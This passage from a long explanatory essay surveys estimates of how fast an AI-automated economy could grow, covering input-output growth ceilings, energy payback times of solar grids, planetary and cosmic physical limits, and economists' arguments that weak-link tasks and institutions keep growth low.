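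A hundredfold error isn't far-fetched for computing, since plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of ten thousand. If computing alone were a hundred times more expensive than assumed, growth would fall by less than a hundredfold because the robots would still be cheap. djbinder accepts that a thousandfold rise in computing costs could slow growth substantially, but expects the effect to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling. This reply relaxes the assumption of fixed technology used in the rest of the calculation.

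### Who would buy the output

An economy that doubles every year needs demand for its products, and wages may not supply it. In a chapter for the conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Pascual Restrepo finds that, once AI can do all the necessary work, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

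During rapid growth, however, most buyers would be companies and governments trying to expand. A mining company buys robots, a robot maker buys steel, and a steelmaker buys power stations. Growth can continue with modest household demand as long as owners expect the extra capacity to be valuable later.

Growth can continue only if people want the additional output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Once growth reached its full rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would expand tenfold in about four years. Further growth would depend on new products, military competition or projects that nobody now has the means to attempt.

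Growth also depends on who owns the machines. If a few people owned nearly everything and wanted little more, the economy might not double every year even if it could. The von Neumann rate is a maximum, and the Ramsey adjustment allows for people who prefer to consume sooner, but neither accounts for owners who already have as much as they want.

### Whether a possible rate is a likely one

Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his results in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo, who reposted the episode on a discussion forum, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is.

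Input-output tables can't show when, or whether, AI will be able to run a steelworks alone. Binder largely agrees that the disagreement is over this question. He argues that most economists, who expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

But full automation alone wouldn't determine how fast the economy would grow. The figures in his table also depend on high saving, short construction times and plants that run day and night. Capable AI doesn't guarantee any of these, and permits and laws could slow construction in particular.

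The calculation makes some low forecasts harder to defend. Anyone who accepts full automation but expects growth to stay at 3% has to explain why people would leave almost all the possible expansion unused, or which cost Binder has greatly underestimated. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers, because workers released from other jobs could move into the remaining ones. This assumes that almost anyone could learn the remaining work.

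### How long today's production methods could last

Input-output tables also assume that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so doubling its output takes twice as much of every input. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years in which the economy changed far less than it would here. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery's share of output is about sixteen times what it is now, and nobody has observed an industrial economy like that.

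Limited resources make the assumption hard to maintain for long. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the objection that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, GDP would reach that level in less than six years.

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock with present methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that increasing it fivefold would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains. At full speed, the economy would grow fivefold in under three years. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal could support a much larger one, but burning that much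 coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

Metals are less of a problem. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times as large, miners would have to use ore containing about 0.15%, and mining each tonne of copper would take roughly 3.3 times as much capital. Below about 0.1%, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron and aluminium ores are plentiful.

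An economy using only today's methods could therefore hold its maximum growth rate for a few years at most. That is long enough to appear clearly in annual GDP, but at least the energy system would have to change during that time. Binder expects new technology to transform production before minerals run out.

### How the ceiling changes with production methods

Even with existing knowledge, the economy could grow faster than the 2017 recipes allow. Companies chose those recipes when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In a robot economy, a machine could do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, while tying up capital for decades would be very costly. If output doubles every year, the economy grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so a cheaper machine with a shorter life is often the better choice.

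Binder recalculates the growth rate with recipes suited to these conditions. He again assumes emergency utilisation and no consumption, and also assumes that AI shortens construction and delivery times to the fastest companies have already achieved. Removing offices, drivers' cabs and other things that exist only for human workers gives a rate of 0.88. Adding better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods raises it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

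Allowing older production methods raises the rate further. The US economy's von Neumann rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines and now need more capital for each unit of output. Binder therefore lets 97 of the 398 sectors choose the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with most of the earlier changes, this gives a rate of 1.69 to 1.84.

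His central range is 1 to 2 per year, or growth of 172% to 639% over a year. The same saving adjustment as before lowers the range to 0.6–1.27 per year, or growth of 82% to 255%.

These figures are less certain than the original ones. Economists have measured how companies substitute labour for capital after small changes in wages, but Binder applies their estimates to a fall of more than 90%. In his calculation, half the sectors cut their capital per unit of output by more than half, not counting the robots and computers that replace workers. The limits on how cheaply companies could build shorter-lived equipment are rough estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. A more cautious version uses old recipes only for goods that he can compare directly in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removes only what exists for human workers. It gives 1.12 per year, still nearly twice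 the original 0.59.

Technical progress doesn't always raise the ceiling on growth. Since 1947, labour-saving machinery has made workers far more productive but lowered the rate at which the capital stock can reproduce itself. Capital-saving progress would raise that rate, and companies would have a strong reason to pursue it once labour was cheap.

A von Neumann rate is therefore a maximum only for a given set of production methods. If AI researchers keep finding methods that need less capital, the maximum keeps rising, and growth can rise with it. This is why Binder stops assuming today's energy technology later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A solar-powered economy can expand only as fast as its panels replace the energy used to build them.

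## Physical limits on growth with better technology

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day. It needs ten days to return the energy that went into it, which is its energy payback time. If an economy runs on these panels and spends all its energy on making more of them, each panel pays for one new panel every ten days. The energy supply therefore can't grow faster than

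g = 1/(energy payback time)

Here the energy supply can grow at a rate of at most 0.1 per day, or 36.5 per year, so it needs about a week or more to double. If each unit of output always needs the same amount of energy, the economy can't grow faster than this either.

Other industries have payback times too, because steelworks contain steel and machine tools are made with machine tools. With 2017 production methods, energy has the longest payback time. In Binder's tables, an electricity industry built from today's solar panels has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits its growth to 0.64 per year. The whole economy could grow at only 0.48 per year, because it also has to build everything else. Oil and gas extraction has a payback time of about 40 days, and an economy running on fossil fuels could grow at 1.15 per year, before allowing for delays. Even if energy were free, that rate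 would rise only to about 1.5, because steel and machinery would then limit growth.

### How fast a solar grid could reproduce

Binder next asks how short the payback time could become after decades of engineering, leaving out speculative technology such as machines that build things atom by atom. The answer depends on two quantities:

payback time in seconds = (kilograms of material per watt) × (joules to make each kilogram)

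Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to produce a material. For example, separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes at least a certain amount of energy, whatever the method. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have barely improved that ratio. Most of the gain therefore has to come from using less material.

Companies now build solar panels to last 25 years outdoors, but one year is enough when capacity doubles every few weeks. Binder's version is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, held down by steel staples. Its two light-absorbing layers are each half a micrometre thick. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes 4.08 MJ to make and averages 40 watts over day and night. It generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours, whereas today's silicon panels take about a year.

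Building the equipment to transmit and store the power takes much more energy than making the film. Chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, and making the battery's materials requires energy to break bonds of similar strength. Even Binder's least energy-intensive design, which stores energy by turning iron ore into iron, takes 3.8 MJ to build for each MJ it can store. With overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. The payback time would be 3.4 days if every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to produce.

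The factories that make the grid also take energy to build. An aluminium smelter needs to run for about 16 days before the energy embodied in its output equals the energy used to build it. This hardly matters if the smelter runs for decades, but in a fast-growing economy most smelters are new and have produced little. Adding up all the processes, Binder finds a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days, with g measured per day. Growth is at its limit when g times the payback time equals 1:

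g·(10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is 0.054 per day, or 20 per year.

| Solar system | Upper limit on g (per year) | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's panels and production methods | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Minimal grid with storage and a 1,000 km line | 35 | 7 days |
| Factories that build the grid added | 20 | 13 days |
| Construction and processing delays added | 16 | 16 days |

The last row assumes the factories are close together. Binder tries several versions of the grid, with and without storage and long power lines. Even when he adds twelve days of transport and waiting at every step, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

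Nobody has built this system. Manufacturers don't yet make the light-absorbing material at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder developed the designs with the AI model Claude, which also sized the factories. Some of the factories are much lighter than real ones. Today's aluminium industry, for instance, takes 38 days to process as much energy as went into building its plants, compared with 16 days in the design.

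Even if the design works, it gives only an upper limit on the whole economy's growth. With present methods and fossil fuels, the slowest single industry would allow growth of 9 per year, far above the economy's 1.15. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but thinks chips, robots and vehicles might, since they have long supply chains and are much harder to analyse from basic physics.

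### Three stages of faster production

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar address the same question by looking at labour instead of energy. They expect AI to speed up physical production in three stages, starting before capable robots are common.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can monitor and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this makes individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, since the best workers and firms already beat the average by roughly those factors. The manual workforce could also double as people who lose office jobs join it. Multiplying the three factors gives twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to a tenfold rise in physical output.

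A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* doubted the last factor because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide. Without that factor, the rise is sixfold. Even a sixfold rise would need more than labour, since a bricklayer who works six times as fast needs six times as many bricks. The gain also happens only once, so the growth rate depends on how long it takes. A tenfold rise is growth of 33% a year if it takes eight years, but 12% a year if it takes twenty.

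In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. First, US manufacturers own physical capital worth about two years of the value they add, so factories could in principle reproduce themselves in two years, or about one if AI managed them better. Second, a $100,000 robot that works day and night might do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories quickly lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management shortens it again. They base their estimate of roughly a year on these calculations, though their appendix ends with a vaguer "order of a few years".

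Growth speeds up if robots get cheaper as companies make more of them. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times. If the growth rate of robots doubles whenever their cost halves, it is proportional to their number raised to a power b, and their number grows hyperbolically. If costs halve after every three doublings of production, b is 1/3. If the number of robots initially doubles in one year, the singularity is then 1/(b·g) = 4.3 years away, where g is the initial growth rate.

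Davidson and Hadshar stop the process when the Earth can't power any more robots. They assume that robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet and need 100 watts each, like a human body. That allows 10^14 robots, a billion times as many as the humanoid robots built so far. If costs fall tenfold for every thousandfold rise in numbers, the doubling time drops from a year to about nine hours. With the slowest learning they consider, it drops to about six days, and with the fastest, to less than a second. No factory could copy itself that quickly, so the learning curve must stop holding before the number of robots reaches 10^14.

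In the calculation, robots also have far more room to improve through learning than most industries do, because an industry that is already large has fewer doublings left. Davidson and Hadshar warn that other machinery that improves more slowly could hold growth back. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and 5% of sunlight is only about 500 times as much. If power stations and heavy industry also need three doublings to halve their costs, their growth rate rises only eightfold over that range. A one-year doubling time would then fall to six or seven weeks.

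The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small objects have more surface for their volume, so they can take in materials faster, and small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks. Their main evidence for this stage comes from biology.

### What fast-growing organisms show

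Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider them too simple to stand in for an economy and prefer animals with brains. At 29°C, a fruit fly matures in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. By their calculation, one pair becomes 202 adults in eight days, a doubling every 29 hours. Rats, their more cautious example, double in about six weeks.

These animals have a large advantage because they eat food that other organisms made. A fruit fly's doubling time doesn't include the time it takes to grow the fruit. Plants are a fairer comparison with a solar-powered economy. Wolffia, a rootless floating plant the size of a pinhead, can double in as little as a day, according to the Salk Institute (2021).

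One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's article objected that solar panels take too long to generate the energy used to make them for machines to double in days. Another replied that sunlight alone can support such speeds, as it does in duckweed, the plant family that includes Wolffia. Binder's panel generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours, which supports the reply, but only for the panel itself.

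But Wolffia only makes more Wolffia. It gets carbon dioxide and minerals from the water around it, and it doesn't need to send electricity across a continent, smelt aluminium or manufacture chips. An economy made of Wolffia would double every day but produce nothing that people now buy except some food. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that fast-growing machines could switch from copying themselves to building more complex machines, or take instructions from AI. They acknowledge that fruit flies can't do this on request. Humans can build complex machines, but they need decades to double their population.

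Organisms don't set a maximum speed for machines either. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, which also requires surviving predators and bad seasons, so it doesn't select for the fastest possible growth alone. One reader compared the argument to treating a cheetah's speed as the limit for robots. Some organisms can double in a day, so that speed is possible for a self-copying system, but we can't tell from this whether an economy could double more slowly or a machine could double faster.

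### How many doublings the Earth has room for

Payback times and the time a fly takes to mature limit how fast growth can be. The supply of sunlight also limits how large a solar-powered economy on Earth can become. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, 8,700 times the power the world now uses. If each unit of output keeps needing the same amount of energy, such an economy has room for about 13 doublings, since 2^13 is 8,192.

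This means the area under the graph of g from today to any later date can't exceed ln 8,700, or about 9.07, so the average growth rate over the next t years is at most 9.07/t.

| Interval from today | Highest possible average g (per year) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.07 | 8,700-fold |
| 10 years | 0.91 | 148% |
| 35 years | 0.26 | 30% |
| 100 years | 0.091 | 9.5% |
| 300 years | 0.030 | 3.1% |

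Growth of 30% a year could therefore last about 35 years, and growth of 3% about three centuries. But the table does not limit how fast the economy can grow at any moment. The thirteenth doubling could take a year or a minute without pushing the economy past the ceiling.

Nobody could use all that sunlight, since much of it falls on oceans or reflects off clouds. Binder's panels would deliver about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land, leaving none for farms, forests or cities. That is 300 times present energy use, or about eight doublings. His designs would also need about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper for the grid, while known resources are 1.5 billion. The panels use only tiny amounts of caesium, but demand for it would exceed known reserves before the grid reached 100 terawatts, so engineers would need substitutes for copper and caesium.

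If the economy grew at an exponential rate of 16 per year, the limit in Binder's last row, output would rise nine-million-fold in a full year. But the land allows only a 300-fold rise, which the economy would reach in about 130 days. Over shorter intervals, such as the fastest week, the payback time and the delays set the maximum growth rate. Over longer ones, such as the fastest year, the amount of land does.

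### Waste heat

Nuclear or fusion power could supply more energy than the sunlight that falls on land, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes the Earth's ability to shed this heat as the hardest of the planet's physical limits to engineer around.

The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space. If machines add heat, the Earth warms until it radiates that heat too. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so 1% more heat raises the temperature by about 0.25%. The Earth radiates as if it were at 255 kelvin, so the increase is about 0.6°C. An economy using 61 times today's energy, all from nuclear sources, would cause this much warming, before counting effects such as melting ice that would add to it. Ten times that much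 energy would cause about 6°C of warming.

In a footnote to *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar say there is room for energy use to rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They warn that producing significantly more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun would make the planet uninhabitable. Damage would begin at far lower levels, since even a thousandfold rise would warm the planet by about 10°C if none of the added energy came from sunlight. Solar power largely avoids this problem because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway, although dark panels on a pale desert absorb more than the sand did.

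Like sunlight, waste heat is a level limit. It also gives people a reason to move the most energy-hungry industries into space.

### Growth beyond the Earth

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, around 19 trillion times the power people now use. Capturing all of it would allow energy use to double 44 times from today's level. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that limit in 44 years and would then need energy from other stars to continue the trend.

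Travel between stars introduces a different kind of limit. Nothing can go faster than light, so after t years of expansion the economy can reach at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. If stars are spread evenly, the number within reach is proportional to t³, and its growth rate is

g = 3/t

If an economy spreads in all directions at the speed of light, and its size is proportional to the number of stars it has reached, it grows like t³. Its growth rate is then 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. The galaxy is a flat disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars grows only like t² and the rate falls to 2/t. At a tenth of the speed of light, the economy reaches fewer stars, but their number grows at the same proportional rate.

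The economy could grow faster for a while by using more of each star's energy, but every star's output is finite. In the long run, the economy's energy supply can't grow exponentially at any rate, even 0.1% a year. The speed of light therefore limits growth to a lower rate the longer expansion continues.

### Atoms and value

All these limits rest on the assumption that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of energy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that growth must slow even without that assumption. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so people would have to get several times the output of today's world economy from each atom.

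Some critics don't see why economic value should have anything to do with atoms. One pointed out that Jeff Bezos has 78 organs and a fortune of $200 billion, or about $3 billion per organ, and that this has no bearing on how rich he can become. Karnofsky accepted that the argument from atoms is an aid to intuition and not a proof.

Another critic suggested that the real limit is information, because a radio station can broadcast an opera without using up any atoms. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can contain, about 10^75 bits for the Earth. Even if today's economy used only one bit, 2% annual growth in the number of bits would reach the Earth's bound in about 8,700 years and the galaxy's in about 12,400. Counting bits instead of atoms therefore allows only a few thousand more years of exponential growth, though it still doesn't determine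 how much a bit is worth.

Economies already grow partly by getting more value from the same energy. Each time the energy needed per unit of output halves, the Earth can support one more doubling of output, so a thousandfold improvement would turn 13 doublings into 23. For steel and aluminium, the energy needed can halve only about once more before reaching the thermodynamic minimum. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for a song, a medical diagnosis or a simulated world. Measured GDP could keep rising through better and newer products, depending on what people spend their money on.

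In a related argument, Ord noted in 2009 that if a region of space can take only finitely many distinguishable states, there is a most valuable state, but we don't know what it is worth or how the maximum value rises with the size of the region. For example, a large digital mind might produce far more wellbeing than many small ones with the same total computing power. He also allowed that some arrangement of matter might have infinite value.

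Karnofsky replied that if such enormously valuable arrangements exist, reaching them would probably take extreme control over the physical world, perhaps through digital people. He would expect output to surge once someone achieved that control, and finds it much harder to imagine the economy reaching these arrangements by growing 2% a year for thousands of years. The fastest growth in history could then come from a change in what the economy produces, while its use of energy and matter hardly grew.

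## The view that slow tasks and slow institutions keep growth low

Many economists expect AI to leave growth close to its present rate for decades, even though physical limits would allow an economy run by machines to double within weeks. In their models, output needs many kinds of work at once, and some of that work stays slow however good AI becomes at the rest. Laws, permits and habits could also slow growth, even if machines could do every task.

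### A singularity in one input

Suppose output needs two inputs, X and Z, which both start at 1 and each receive half of all spending. X is work that AI can do, and Z is work that only people can do. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output Y follows

1/Y = ½·(1/X) + ½·(1/Z)

Now let X reach infinity in ten years while Z stays at 1:

X = 1/(1 − t/10)

As t approaches 10, 1/X falls to zero and 1/Y falls to ½, so output only doubles. Putting X into the first equation gives Y = 20/(20 − t), which grows at a rate of 1/(20 − t). Growth therefore rises from 5% a year to 10% and then stops.

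Output growth here is X's growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. At the start, X grows by 10% a year and has half of the spending, so output grows by 5%. A year before the singularity, X grows by 100% a year, but it has become so cheap that its share is only 9%, so output grows by 9%. Even if X stopped at 100 times its starting level instead of becoming infinite, output would still reach 1.98 times its own starting level.

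The doubling limits the level of output, and the peak growth rate also depends on how quickly the economy reaches that limit. If X went to infinity in one year instead of ten, the annual growth rate would rise from 50% to 100% over that year. Slow growth in Z changes the result only a little. If Z grew by 1% a year, output growth would peak at 12% in the ten-year case and then drop to 1%.

Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If an input with a share s of spending becomes infinite and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

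(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and is below 1. The table applies other elasticities to the ten-year example.

| Elasticity | Final output (start = 1) | Growth rate at the start | One year before the singularity | At the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 5% | 32% | infinite |

With an elasticity of 0.3, growth falls from the first day, so output figures would give no sign of the approaching singularity. With 0.75, output never exceeds eight times its starting level, but its growth rate rises without limit. Output grows by 214% over the last year. Growth has a maximum if the elasticity is at or below 1/(1 + b), where b is the exponent of X's hyperbola, and rises without limit if the elasticity is higher. Once the elasticity reaches 1, output becomes infinite too.

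### Baumol effects and weak links

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often come to make up less of GDP, while slower ones, including many services, make up more. Televisions have become cheap, for example, while health care and child care have become more expensive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI and conclude that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across sectors slowed overall productivity growth in the US.

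In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because rubber seals became brittle in the cold. Jones points out that a person with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Although computers do arithmetic almost instantly, people still have to decide what to calculate.

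In slides for a talk of the same name, Jones (2026) shows that computers' share of US output has stayed at a few per cent since the 1980s, because falling prices have offset the spread of computers. He also notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because the job involves much besides reading scans.

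Research has weak links too. *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, discusses a simplified version of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which inventing something takes many tasks and none can be skipped. If machines do half of the tasks and the people who did them stay idle, invention is no faster, just as an assembly line moves at the pace of its slowest worker. If those people retrain, the remaining tasks get twice as many workers and take half the time.

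The economist Matt Clancy uses this model to explain why a century of automation didn't speed up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees 1% of the workers for the remaining tasks. If new ideas also become harder to find, so that every task takes 1% more work each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. On this account, growth becomes explosive only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

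### What automating part of the economy would add

Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that automating a small sector adds very little to GDP. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If AI made it unlimited and free, GDP would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with a lower one. Work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up roughly a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of that work would raise GDP by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar example from Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure if the elasticity is 0.2, whereas output would double if it were 0.5.

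These calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the displaced office workers stay idle. If those workers all moved into manual jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 48% instead of 18%.

Whether people can switch tasks matters even more when machines take over most tasks. The hundredfold rise in output that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate for 90% automation requires all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks to move to the remaining ones. If none could move, output would rise tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the rises would be 27-fold and 2.7-fold. A pessimist about growth therefore has to assume a low elasticity and also explain why people can't retrain or why automation would take many decades.

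Nobody has measured the relevant elasticity well. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti instead need the elasticity between tasks, such as designing a house and pouring its foundations. When wages rise, firms also hand more tasks to machines. Estimates for capital and labour include some of that switching, so they don't show that tasks replace one another as easily.

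Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1% of output in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and obtained 0.7 points a year, or about 7% of output over the decade. Neither increase would stand out in the growth figures, but the estimates don't rule out a sharp acceleration after the decade ends.

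### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Tonetti try to measure weak links in past growth. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that each industry has always needed and to judge, from published sources, how far machines had taken over each one. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in the US business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved faster than people at the tasks they did, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

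Jones and Tonetti call this way of measuring automation "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their model gives a simple rule for growth while capital's share of income is steady. If x is the rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks, income per person grows at about

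g = 0.005 + x/(1 − σ)

The first term is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, 0.5% a year. Historically, x has been 0.017 per year. With σ = 0.3, growth reaches 30% a year, an instantaneous rate of 0.26, only if x rises to 0.18. At that rate, machines would take over about half of the remaining human tasks every four years. In this model, explosive growth can therefore happen without full automation, but only while automation is about ten times as fast as in the past.

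In the first of their two projections, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. This holds whether machines eventually do all tasks or people keep 3% of them forever. The two cases diverge after about 75 years. With full automation, growth explodes, but if people keep 3% of tasks, growth rises to a peak and eventually falls to 0.5% a year.

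Jones and Tonetti's baseline lies between these two, with people's share of the tasks shrinking towards zero but never reaching it. Long-run growth in income per person is then

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly output feeds back into ideas and automation. Their estimate of Φ is 0.95, and with population growth of 1% a year, growth climbs extremely slowly towards 19%. This maximum is very sensitive to Φ. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 32% if Φ were 0.97, and if Φ were above 1, growth would have no maximum. A small error in measuring the past therefore changes the predicted peak completely, while hardly affecting the forecast for the next few decades.

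In the other projection, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Φ is 2.06, which corresponds to a hyperbola with b = 1.06. The formula 1/(b·g) gives a singularity about 23 years after the start, but the full model takes about 40 years because the tasks people still do slow growth until then.

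### Doubts about increasing returns

The essay on explosive growth from the Foundation for American Innovation questions the assumption of increasing returns in hyperbolic growth models. Suppose a pizzeria spends its profits on finding better ways to make pizza, sells more and improves further. Eventually people have had enough pizza and switch to hamburgers. Few of the ideas for making pizza help with making hamburgers, so the improvement has to start again. One firm or industry can therefore have increasing returns even if the economy as a whole doesn't.

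The essay also cites Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity rises by roughly equal steps, not by equal percentages. If productivity is 100 and rises by 1 each year, it grows by 1% now but only 0.5% a year once it reaches 200. New technologies such as electricity occasionally make the steps larger, but Philippon finds only one such change in the United States in 130 years, around 1930. If AI made the steps ten times larger, growth would jump from 1% to a peak of 10%, then fall to 5% within ten years. The essay expresses doubt that growth could stay at 30% for long.

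Both points count against a singularity but don't settle how fast an automated economy could grow. The machines in Binder's model copy themselves without new ideas, so his doubling time of about a year requires only constant returns. Philippon's data come from a period when people did the research. If machines did it, the number of researchers could rise with output, and nobody has data on productivity in such an economy.

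### Replies that need full automation

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies to Jones that once machines can do every task, no slow human task is left to limit output. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. He reads Jones and Tonetti's assumptions as putting such robots in the 2040s or later, and thinks this difference in dates explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. He accepts that weak links will remain after 2030, but expects them to be things like energy supply.

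Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will soon outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He bases this partly on AI's rapid progress on long computer tasks, which he assumes will carry over to physical ones. His reply is logically sound, but it depends on this forecast about robots.

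Trammell and Korinek offer a reply that doesn't need a date. If it's possible at any cost to build machines that can do all work, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. In their model, firms start to replace workers with robots once

capital per worker > (cost of a robot) × a/(1 − a)

where a is capital's share of income. With the figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the United States, capital per worker is about $424,000 and a is 0.3. A robot that did everything one worker does would therefore already pay for itself at a price just under $1 million, ignoring running costs. If it cost $10 million, capital per worker would have to rise about tenfold, which takes more than a century at 2% a year. The argument makes full automation likely in the end, but economic growth alone could take a very long time to bring it about.

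Slow tasks could also make the eventual peak higher. In the two-input example, suppose AI has raised X to 1,000 while Z is still 1, which limits output to 2. If machines then learn to do Z and raise it tenfold, output goes from 2 to almost 20. If they had raised Z tenfold at the start, when X was only 1, output would have gone from 1 to 1.8. In their debate, Tamay Besiroglu uses this reasoning to argue that bottlenecks may delay explosive growth instead of preventing it, since the improvements they hold back take effect once the last slow tasks are automated.

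Even under full automation, people might choose to keep some work human. Machines can already pour coffee, yet the Foundation for American Innovation notes that a barista in Washington earns $17.47 an hour plus tips, because well-paid customers will pay for a person to do it. Child care, sport and religious services could stay human for similar reasons. If people spent most of their income on such services, measured growth would slow.

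Machines could still multiply, however. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build more machines without help, while people remain essential for making consumer goods. If the number of people strictly limits the output of those goods, consumption grows slowly even if machines multiply quickly. If machines and people each keep a fixed share in making consumer goods, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the machines' growth rate. With a machine share of one third and machines growing at a continuous rate of 0.6 per year, consumption grows at 0.2 per year, which compounds to 22% a year. This requires full automation only of mining, construction and manufacturing.

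### Replies that allow for some human work

Besiroglu thinks even lasting bottlenecks would have to cover perhaps 25% of tasks or more to prevent explosive growth. In the debate, he defines explosive growth as ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, or about 20% a year in output per person. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and everyone retrains for them, output can rise 16-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and about sevenfold when it is 0.3. A 16-fold rise means average growth of 20% a year if it takes 15 years, but only 10% if it takes 30. His argument therefore requires most of the automation to happen within about 15 years, though it doesn't require full automation.

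Companies also have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out, because one stock of ideas improves all tasks together. The model also has no digital workers, which companies could add as quickly as they could buy computers. Including either could speed up growth while people still do some of the work, but Coey hasn't modeled by how much.

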